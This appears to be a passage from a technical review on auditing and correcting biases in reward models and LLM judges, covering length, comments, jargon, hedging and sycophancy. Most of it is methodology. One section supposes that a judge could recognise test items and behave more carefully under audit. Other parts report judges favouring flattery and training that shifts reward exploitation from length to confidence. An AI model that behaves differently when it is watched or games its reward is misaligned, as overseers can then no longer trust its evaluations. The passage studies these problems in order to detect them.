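On two other datasets, correcting for length made the results worse. SummEval contains machine-written summaries with human quality scores, and people tended to score the longer summaries higher. Over 20 articles, the correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, it lowered the share of the two best answers found from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because the reference ranking came from GPT-4, which ranks detailed answers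 higher, so longer answers may rank well there without being better. The SummEval result is more convincing because people supplied the scores, although 20 articles is a small sample.

The corrections also differed. On LLMBar, the regression learned from human labels how to use length. On SummEval and Nectar, Xu and colleagues used the model described earlier, whose prior attributes part of the association between length and apparent quality to bias. A regression trained on SummEval's human scores could have learned to give longer summaries more credit. The contrast therefore shows that the benefit of assuming length is irrelevant depends on the items, but other length corrections could still work on natural text.

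### Planted errors and natural errors

A coding assistant's own bugs may differ a lot from the ones Weon and Kang planted by making small changes to working programs. The assistant may misread the request and write a tidy program that solves a slightly different problem. A planted bug might be easier to notice because it clashes with the code around it, or harder because everything else is right. The audit's effect of correctness, 0.158 points in terse code, could therefore overstate or understate the effect in the assistant's programs.

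RM-Bench has planted errors in chat and natural errors in maths and code. On its hard comparisons, the leading reward model of 2024 did much worse in maths and code than overall. This is consistent with natural errors being harder to detect, but the subject changes along with the kind of error, so maths may just be harder to judge.

Natural errors also vary with the model that makes them, and Pombal and colleagues' results suggest that strong models make subtler mistakes. Planted errors that resemble a weak model's mistakes could make a judge look better at catching errors than it would be with a strong model's answers.

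An auditor can build closely matched pairs from natural errors by repairing them. For each problem, the auditor collects one program from the assistant that passes the tests and one that fails. The auditor plants a bug in the first and repairs the second with the smallest change that makes it pass. This gives two pairs of correct and incorrect code, one with a planted error and one with a natural error. Adding a commented version of each of the four programs shows whether comments outweigh both kinds of error equally. If repairing a natural bug raised the score by only 0.05 points while comments still added about 0.15, the original audit would have understated the risk of choosing commented buggy code.

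Some failed responses can't be fixed with a small edit because the whole approach is wrong. The auditor should count these and compare them separately with complete correct solutions, though the responses in each pair will differ in more than correctness.

### Whether a judge recognises a test item

Constructed texts often contain traces of how they were made. In the first version of the code audit, a classifier could partly predict from layout alone which programs were buggy. An LLM judge might use similar traces to detect that it is being tested and apply its instructions more carefully than usual. The audit would then underestimate the judge's biases.

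Counterfactual pairs are especially easy to recognise as tests when the judge sees both versions together. Two answers that give the same facts in the same order, but differ by one compliment, would be an odd pair in ordinary use. The judge may also give the compliment more weight because nothing else distinguishes the answers, as GPT-4.1 did with small rating differences in the shopping study. It could do this without recognising a test, so a difference in how it judges constructed and natural pairs is not enough to show that it recognised one.

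To test for recognition separately, the auditor can randomly describe the same pairs to the judge either as part of a benchmark or as answers awaiting delivery to users. If the preference for compliments is weaker under the benchmark description, the judge's beliefs about the purpose of the task affect its verdicts. Such an effect is plausible because, in Chae and colleagues' experiment, telling judges that a selection was their own raised its score by about 0.4 points, whether or not this was true. But that label concerned authorship rather than testing, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

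The auditor can also mix constructed and natural items and ask the judge, in a separate call, which ones look like tests. If the judge can't tell them apart, test recognition is unlikely to explain the results. If it can, the auditor should find out what identified the constructed items and remove it. Showing each version in its own call, against an ordinary answer from another chatbot, avoids the most obvious clue.

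A reward model receives no task description for the auditor to vary. Its scores may still behave differently on constructed text unlike anything in its training data. Comparing natural responses with lightly edited ones is a better check than asking the model about tests.

### Checking experiments against real decisions

In experiments on people, respondents may also choose differently when nothing depends on their answer. Political scientists tested this in Switzerland, where some municipalities used to decide foreign residents' citizenship applications by referendum. Voters received an official description of each applicant before voting. The researchers estimated how each attribute in these descriptions had affected the real votes, then ran survey experiments with the same attributes on a representative sample from the same population.

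The survey experiments reproduced the real effects well. The most accurate design, a conjoint that showed two applicants side by side, gave estimates within about 2 percentage points of the real effects on average. Invented profiles can therefore predict real decisions, at least under these conditions. But the survey closely resembled the real decision, because the voters had also read short descriptions with a fixed set of attributes. The result therefore supports audits of hotel cards or product listings more strongly than audits of prose.

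An LLM judge has no personal stake in its decisions, but its task in an audit may still differ from its task in ordinary use. A company's judge may receive a long rubric and the whole conversation, while the audit shows it only a question and two answers. Using the full production prompt in the audit removes this difference. The auditor can then make the same check as in Switzerland by comparing the effects in the experiment with the judge's verdicts on pairs of natural responses.

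### Natural base items, small edits and a natural holdout

Brunswik accepted that researchers would often need to combine representative and systematic designs. In a 1937 study of face perception, he and a colleague crossed the features of schematic faces but left out unrealistic combinations. Auditors can make their test items more realistic still by starting from natural responses.

The auditor draws a random sample of the responses that the preference model scores in use, together with their prompts. For each response, the auditor makes the smallest edit that changes the attribute, such as removing comments from a program that has them or adding comments to one that doesn't. Other attributes, including unmeasured ones, keep their natural frequencies and correlations. This is close to the design de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend for a single attribute. RATE also starts from natural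 responses. It estimates separate effects for responses with and without the attribute, which is useful here because an edit may fit one group much better than the other. For example, removing five headings from a long report leaves a plausible text, but adding five headings to a one-line answer does not.

A natural sample will contain few examples of rare combinations, so the auditor should add a smaller crossed set that covers them. The auditor can then use the natural sample to estimate how much the attribute matters now, and the crossed set to see what could happen if the chatbot's style changed. The two averages should be reported separately, because pooling them would average over a mixture of responses that doesn't occur in practice.

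*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) combines natural and constructed evidence to find how a reward model represents length. It trains one number inside a sparse autoencoder to follow natural differences in word count, and uses lengthened and shortened rewrites to establish which direction means "longer". A separate training term captures whatever all the rewrites have in common, so that the rewriter's habits don't count as part of length.

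The final check is to test the estimates on a natural holdout, a set of unedited pairs that the auditor doesn't use to design the experiment or estimate the effects. Suppose the experiment finds that a list adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning. In natural pairs that people rate as equally good, an answer with a list should then beat one without a list about 60% of the time, if the answers don't differ consistently in other ways that affect the judge's choice. If it wins 75% of the time, the judge probably also rewards something that usually accompanies lists, or lists have a larger effect in natural text. If it wins only half the time, the constructed items may have exaggerated the effect, or natural answers with lists may have some other feature that the judge penalises.

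Results for the unmodified reward models in the same study show why a holdout is worth having. Liu and colleagues tested five models on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of pairs from real human votes in which style conflicts with the human preference. The models chose the preferred response this often:

| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard comparisons | Arena-StyleConflict |
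|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |

Every model did worse on the human votes, but this doesn't prove that constructed items understate the problem. A vote can be careless or a matter of taste, and selecting pairs in which the vote went against style may select many such votes. The change in ranking is harder to explain by these votes, because all five models were tested on the same pairs. The Skywork model was the best of the five on the constructed comparisons and the second worst on the human votes. Five models are too few to show how well one ranking generally predicts the other, but a developer choosing the Skywork model for its RM-Bench score would have good reason to test it on natural pairs before using it.

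## When a measured effect is a bias, and what correcting it does

An experiment measures sensitivity, how much a score changes when an attribute changes. Calling that sensitivity a bias adds the claim that the score should change less, or not at all. That claim depends on the construct, the quality the score is supposed to measure.

It is hard to say whether a reward model that favors commented code is biased. If the score should measure whether code works, rewarding comments is a bias, since they can't affect whether a program passes its unit tests. But someone who has to maintain the code may reasonably prefer the commented version, and the reward model learned from general preferences, not test results. Weon and Kang, who used unit tests as their standard, therefore limit their claim to correctness under the benchmark's tests. Even if comments count toward quality, the size of the effect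 is hard to defend. The model scored commented buggy code about as high as terse correct code, though few programmers would consider a docstring enough to make up for a bug.

### Choosing a standard

A mechanical test is easy to repeat, but it covers only the properties it checks. For most prose, the auditor has to argue for a standard or ask people.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, argue for a standard for hedging. They compared plain answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model that is competent at the task should rank the four kinds of answer as follows:

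$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{incorrect, hedged}) \ge r(\text{incorrect})$$

Hedging should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one. Because this is a crossover interaction, an auditor who measured only the main effect of hedging could find zero either in a model that ignores hedges or in one that treats them correctly. All five reward models in the study violated the standard by preferring the unhedged version of an incorrect answer.

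The argument is still open to dispute because it makes the value of a hedge depend on whether the answer was correct. A doctor with good reason to be unsure may give a hedged diagnosis that proves right, and this ranking places it below a confident lucky guess.

Human judgement is the standard for attributes, such as list formatting, where nobody has a convincing argument for how a judge should treat them. Lists can make an answer easier to read, but they can also break up an explanation that needs continuous prose, so it isn't obvious how often a judge should prefer them.

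### Comparing preference models with a human majority

Bharadwaj and colleagues used human judgement as the standard for five attributes, with 100 queries for each: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. For length, structure and jargon, they used ordinary questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Testing sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, which call for specific answers.

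GPT-4o wrote the answers and produced each pair by rewriting an answer twice, as in RATE. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of comparisons, and three LLM judges evaluated the pairs. Three people also judged each pair. Paid online workers judged four of the attributes, and the researchers themselves judged vagueness because those questions required expertise.

For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the attribute, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority does. Over $N$ pairs,

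$$
\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|
$$

Skew is how often the model chooses the version with more of the attribute. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree.

Averaged over the five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists. The models chose the list 89.5% of the time, but this does not indicate a strong bias because people chose it about as often. Their preference for the longer version was weaker, at 60.1%, but differed more from that of people, since the human majority preferred it in only 33.7% of pairs. LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

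Matching rates don't guarantee agreement on individual pairs. If a model and a human majority each chose lists 89.5% of the time, but their choices were unrelated, they would disagree on

$$2 \times 0.895 \times 0.105 = 18.8\%$$

of the pairs. The observed 15% is only a little lower, so most of the agreement on lists comes from both choosing them nearly every time. For jargon, the reward models' skew was 47.5% and the human rate 20.9%. Unrelated choices at these rates would disagree 48.5% of the time, and the observed disagreement was slightly higher. The models' choices therefore seem to say almost nothing about which technical answers people would accept.

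### How reliable the human majority is

The published agreement rates exclude pairs with a tie or a three-way split. For the remaining pairs, the rates imply that all three people made the same choice 57% of the time for vagueness, 42% for structure, 32% for jargon, 22% for sycophancy and 16% for length. Three people choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time, or somewhat less often if they could also call a tie. For length and sycophancy, the majority verdict on a single pair is therefore weak evidence of what most people would prefer. The majority's overall rate of choosing each version is more informative. The majority chose the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, which would be very unlikely if people had no preference about length.

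Noisy votes also inflate miscalibration. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of choosing the version that most people would prefer. The majority of three people then chooses that version 64.8% of the time, so a model that always chose it would still disagree with the recorded majority in about 35% of pairs. Part of the 39.4% miscalibration must come from such noise, and more judgements per pair would reduce the noise.

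Human judgement is hardest to use as a standard for sycophancy. If people like flattery, a model that matches their preferences will reward it, so a developer who wants honest answers may prefer a model that gives flattery less weight than people do. The vagueness results have a different weakness, because the people who judged the pairs had already described vagueness as a flaw.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

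Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the reward models' training examples. When only one of the two responses was structured as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the counterfactual pairs, having more of an attribute correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The models may have turned small imbalances in the training data into much stronger preferences.

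To weaken these preferences, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had the attribute, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward models further to prefer the original chosen response to this altered one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, stayed about the same. The changes in percentage points were as follows:

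| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Retraining clearly improved the models only on vagueness and jargon. The new examples always put the attribute in the losing response, so retraining weakened the models' preference for all five attributes. For lists and sycophancy, the models' rates were already equal to or below the human rates, and retraining moved them further away. Matching the human rate on lists would require some new examples with a list in the winning response.

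The same GPT-4o rewriting prompts produced both the training and test pairs, so the improvement may be partly specific to how GPT-4o writes jargon or vague text.

### Subtracting what surface features predict

Residualization corrects the scores and leaves the model unchanged. Weon and Kang took nine measurements of each program's format, including its length, its number of comments and whether it had a docstring. They fitted a linear regression that predicted the reward from these measurements, then subtracted the prediction:

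$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - \hat{g}(\text{format})$$

They fitted the regression on four fifths of the programs and used it to adjust the scores of the remaining fifth. They repeated this for each fifth, so a program's own score never affected its correction.

| Average effect | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
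| Correct instead of buggy, terse | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Correct instead of buggy, commented | +0.087 | +0.084 |

The correction reduced the main effect of comments from 0.1185 to −0.003 and hardly changed the main effect of correctness. Correctness still counts for less in commented code. This interaction remained, at −0.076 compared with −0.071 before, because the correction subtracted about 0.12 from the effect of comments on both correct and buggy programs. The terse correct program now beats the commented buggy one on 58.6% of problems, up from 50.7%.

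In 341 of the 353 problems, the correct and buggy programs had identical format measurements, so residualization subtracted nearly the same number from both scores. The balanced design therefore guaranteed that the effect of correctness would be stable, so this stability doesn't show that residualization can separate quality from style.

The choice of measurements matters too. The straight-line correction for length described earlier made the effect of the docstring style on correct code larger, not smaller. Even the nine measurements were not enough for new styles of comment. Weon and Kang applied the correction, without refitting it, to three styles it had not seen:

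| Addition to a correct program | Original effect | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Comment above the function, docstring listing inputs and outputs, comment before the return line | −0.159 | +0.195 |
| Comment at the end of every statement | −1.150 | −0.185 |
| Docstring at the top of the file and blank lines | −0.340 | −0.695 |

The correction reversed one effect, reduced another and doubled the third. Fitting it on both the original style and the first style in this table left larger effects for the other two styles (−0.578 and −1.024). An auditor who tests a correction only on the kind of edit used to fit it will miss these failures.

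### When a correction removes quality

In natural responses, style and quality are often correlated, and then residualization can remove quality. Let $c$ be quality and $a$ a style attribute, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of $\rho$. Suppose the score is

$$s = \gamma c + \beta a + \varepsilon$$

where $\beta$ is the direct effect of style and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The best linear prediction of $s$ from $a$ is $(\gamma\rho + \beta)\,a$. Subtracting it leaves

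$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = \gamma\,(c - \rho a) + \varepsilon$$

If the judge has no style preference, $\beta$ is 0 and there is nothing to correct, but the procedure still subtracts $\gamma\rho a$. Weon and Kang simulated such a judge with $\rho = 0.8$. A good item scored higher than a bad one 97.3% of the time before the correction and 74.8% after it.

They found a similar loss with three LLM judges that showed no overall preference for comments. They left the programs and scores unchanged but selected samples in which comments appeared increasingly often on the correct programs. When every correct program had comments and no buggy one did, the correction caused the rate at which correct programs beat buggy ones to fall by 27 to 33 percentage points.

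Testing only on difficult items can hide such damage. In one dataset, a model scored sentences on whether they answered a question. On the sentences where surface features such as shared words were misleading, the correction raised the chance that a relevant sentence outscored an irrelevant one from 70.6% to 88.2%. But over the whole dataset, it lowered that chance from 93.2% to 83.6%.

Xu and colleagues use a rule they call a trusted-anchor gate to decide whether to correct a judge on a particular task. The developer collects a few comparisons with trusted labels and fits a model to the judge's verdicts with and without a style term. The developer applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one.

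The gate very rarely allowed a harmful correction, but it often blocked a useful one. Where correcting for style would have helped, the gate allowed the correction 22% of the time with five labels and 59% with 40. With 40 labels, the gated method found 76% of the five best answers, compared with 61% for simple win counts and 85% when the correction was always on. Buying 40 labels from a stronger model costs about 14 cents, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons, although a developer can reuse the labels. The labels also have to be free of the bias being corrected. If the stronger model is also biased toward elaboration, the gate may block a correction that people would support.

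### Biases that persist or reverse

Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can leave it preferring short ones. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths problems, comparing an incorrect answer with either a concise correct answer (171 words on average) or a wordy correct one (477 words). By their standard, a model should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older OpenAssistant model chose it more often when it was wordy, but several newer models chose it less often. The newer models' developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

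The OpenAssistant model is also the larger model in Weon and Kang's code audit, where it penalised comments. So it rewards extra text in maths answers but penalises it in programs, and no single length correction could suit both.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compared corrections on RM-Bench, where the correct response has the richer style in the easy comparisons and the plainer style in the hard ones. One method subtracts a fixed penalty per character from the reward. Another fits a smooth curve relating reward to length and subtracts the reward that the curve predicts.

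| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, fitted curve | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B, uncorrected | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B, fitted curve | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

The fitted curve almost eliminated the difference between easy and hard accuracy for GRM-Gemma2-2B, but reversed it for FsfairX. FsfairX's overall score does not show this reversal. Shinoda and colleagues' own method holds selected neurons at typical values and corrects five style attributes together. It changed the scores much less than the curve did, and slightly lowered accuracy on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs. They suggest corrections for different attributes may interfere with one another.

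Other biases remain in recent reward models. Fein and colleagues found that hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and that the position of an answer in a list of options affected all five models. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the models could answer correctly without a hint, the models favored the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Rewards also correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models.

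Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases from the models' internal activations. They averaged the activations for texts with an attribute and for texts without it, and took the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each activation $h$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The correction reduced the effects of length and hedging, and of position in some models, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point. It didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks. A user's suggestion can be useful evidence, so the bias may be hard to separate from the useful signal.

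### When training shifts to another attribute

A correction can succeed on the attribute it targets and still make a chatbot worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe how penalising one attribute can push training towards others that are correlated with it. They call this bias substitution when another irrelevant attribute shifts and true quality doesn't improve.

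They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\text{reward} = R - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated the training four times at each setting. Without the penalty, training left the chatbot's stated confidence and factual accuracy unchanged.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
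|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance of stating higher confidence for a correct answer than for an incorrect one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only response length and that test would have called the penalty a success. Sycophancy didn't clearly change either.

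The comparison with $\lambda = 0$ is good evidence that the penalty caused these changes, but how it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the training moved from exploiting length to exploiting confidence, which reward models tend to favour. The chatbot might also have dropped hedges because they take up tokens, and shorter answers may have left less room for reasoning.

### Why the same audit can precede different outcomes

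Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of audit texts can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their example, a reward model scores a response by adding its length, confidence and quality with equal weights. People care only about quality, and the correction removes length from the sum.

Training raises whatever the reward model scores, along with anything correlated with it in the language model's own responses. Let $\rho_{LC}$ be the correlation between length and confidence in those responses, and $\rho_{LQ}$ the correlation between length and quality. A setting $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to the original. If all three attributes have a standard deviation of 1, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated, removing length from the reward changes the result of training by

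$$
\text{change in confidence} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \text{change in quality} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}
$$

With $\beta = 1$, four language models could give these results:

| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but confidence shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
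| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the language model. They share the same reward model, correction and audit texts, so every score calculated from those texts is the same. In the length experiment, confidence rose when length fell, which the formula predicts if the chatbot's longer responses contained more hedging.

A factorial audit can't predict what training will do, because it deliberately makes the attributes independent and so removes the correlations that determine the outcome. An audit of length alone can show that a correction has removed the effect of length in the test items, but not that training with the corrected model will be safe for other attributes.

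### Checking a correction in use

Lamparth and colleagues tested the fitted-curve correction on five reward models by having each select the best of several responses. Across all prompts, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five models favoured shorter responses after the correction. For three of them, the absolute correlation was larger than before. One model's selections became 3.6 percentage points less accurate on maths problems.

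Fein and colleagues got better results in a similar test by removing a direction from the activations. The average size of the correlation within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five models.

Tests of this kind rarely cover other attributes. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference biases, and none reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Twelve found better results after training or selection but didn't report changes across a stated set of other attributes. None measured confidence in the resulting responses.

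An auditor can add such a test without training a chatbot. A language model writes, for example, 16 responses to each of several hundred natural prompts, and each reward model, original and corrected, selects the response it scores highest for each prompt. The auditor then compares the two sets on correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Because the outcome can depend on the language model, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two from different families. If the corrected model selects shorter responses that are equally accurate and no more confident or sycophantic, the correction has passed a much harder test than showing no length effect on constructed pairs. If confidence rises, the auditor can add hedging as a factor in the next experiment to test whether the reward model penalises it directly or the shorter responses just contain fewer hedges.
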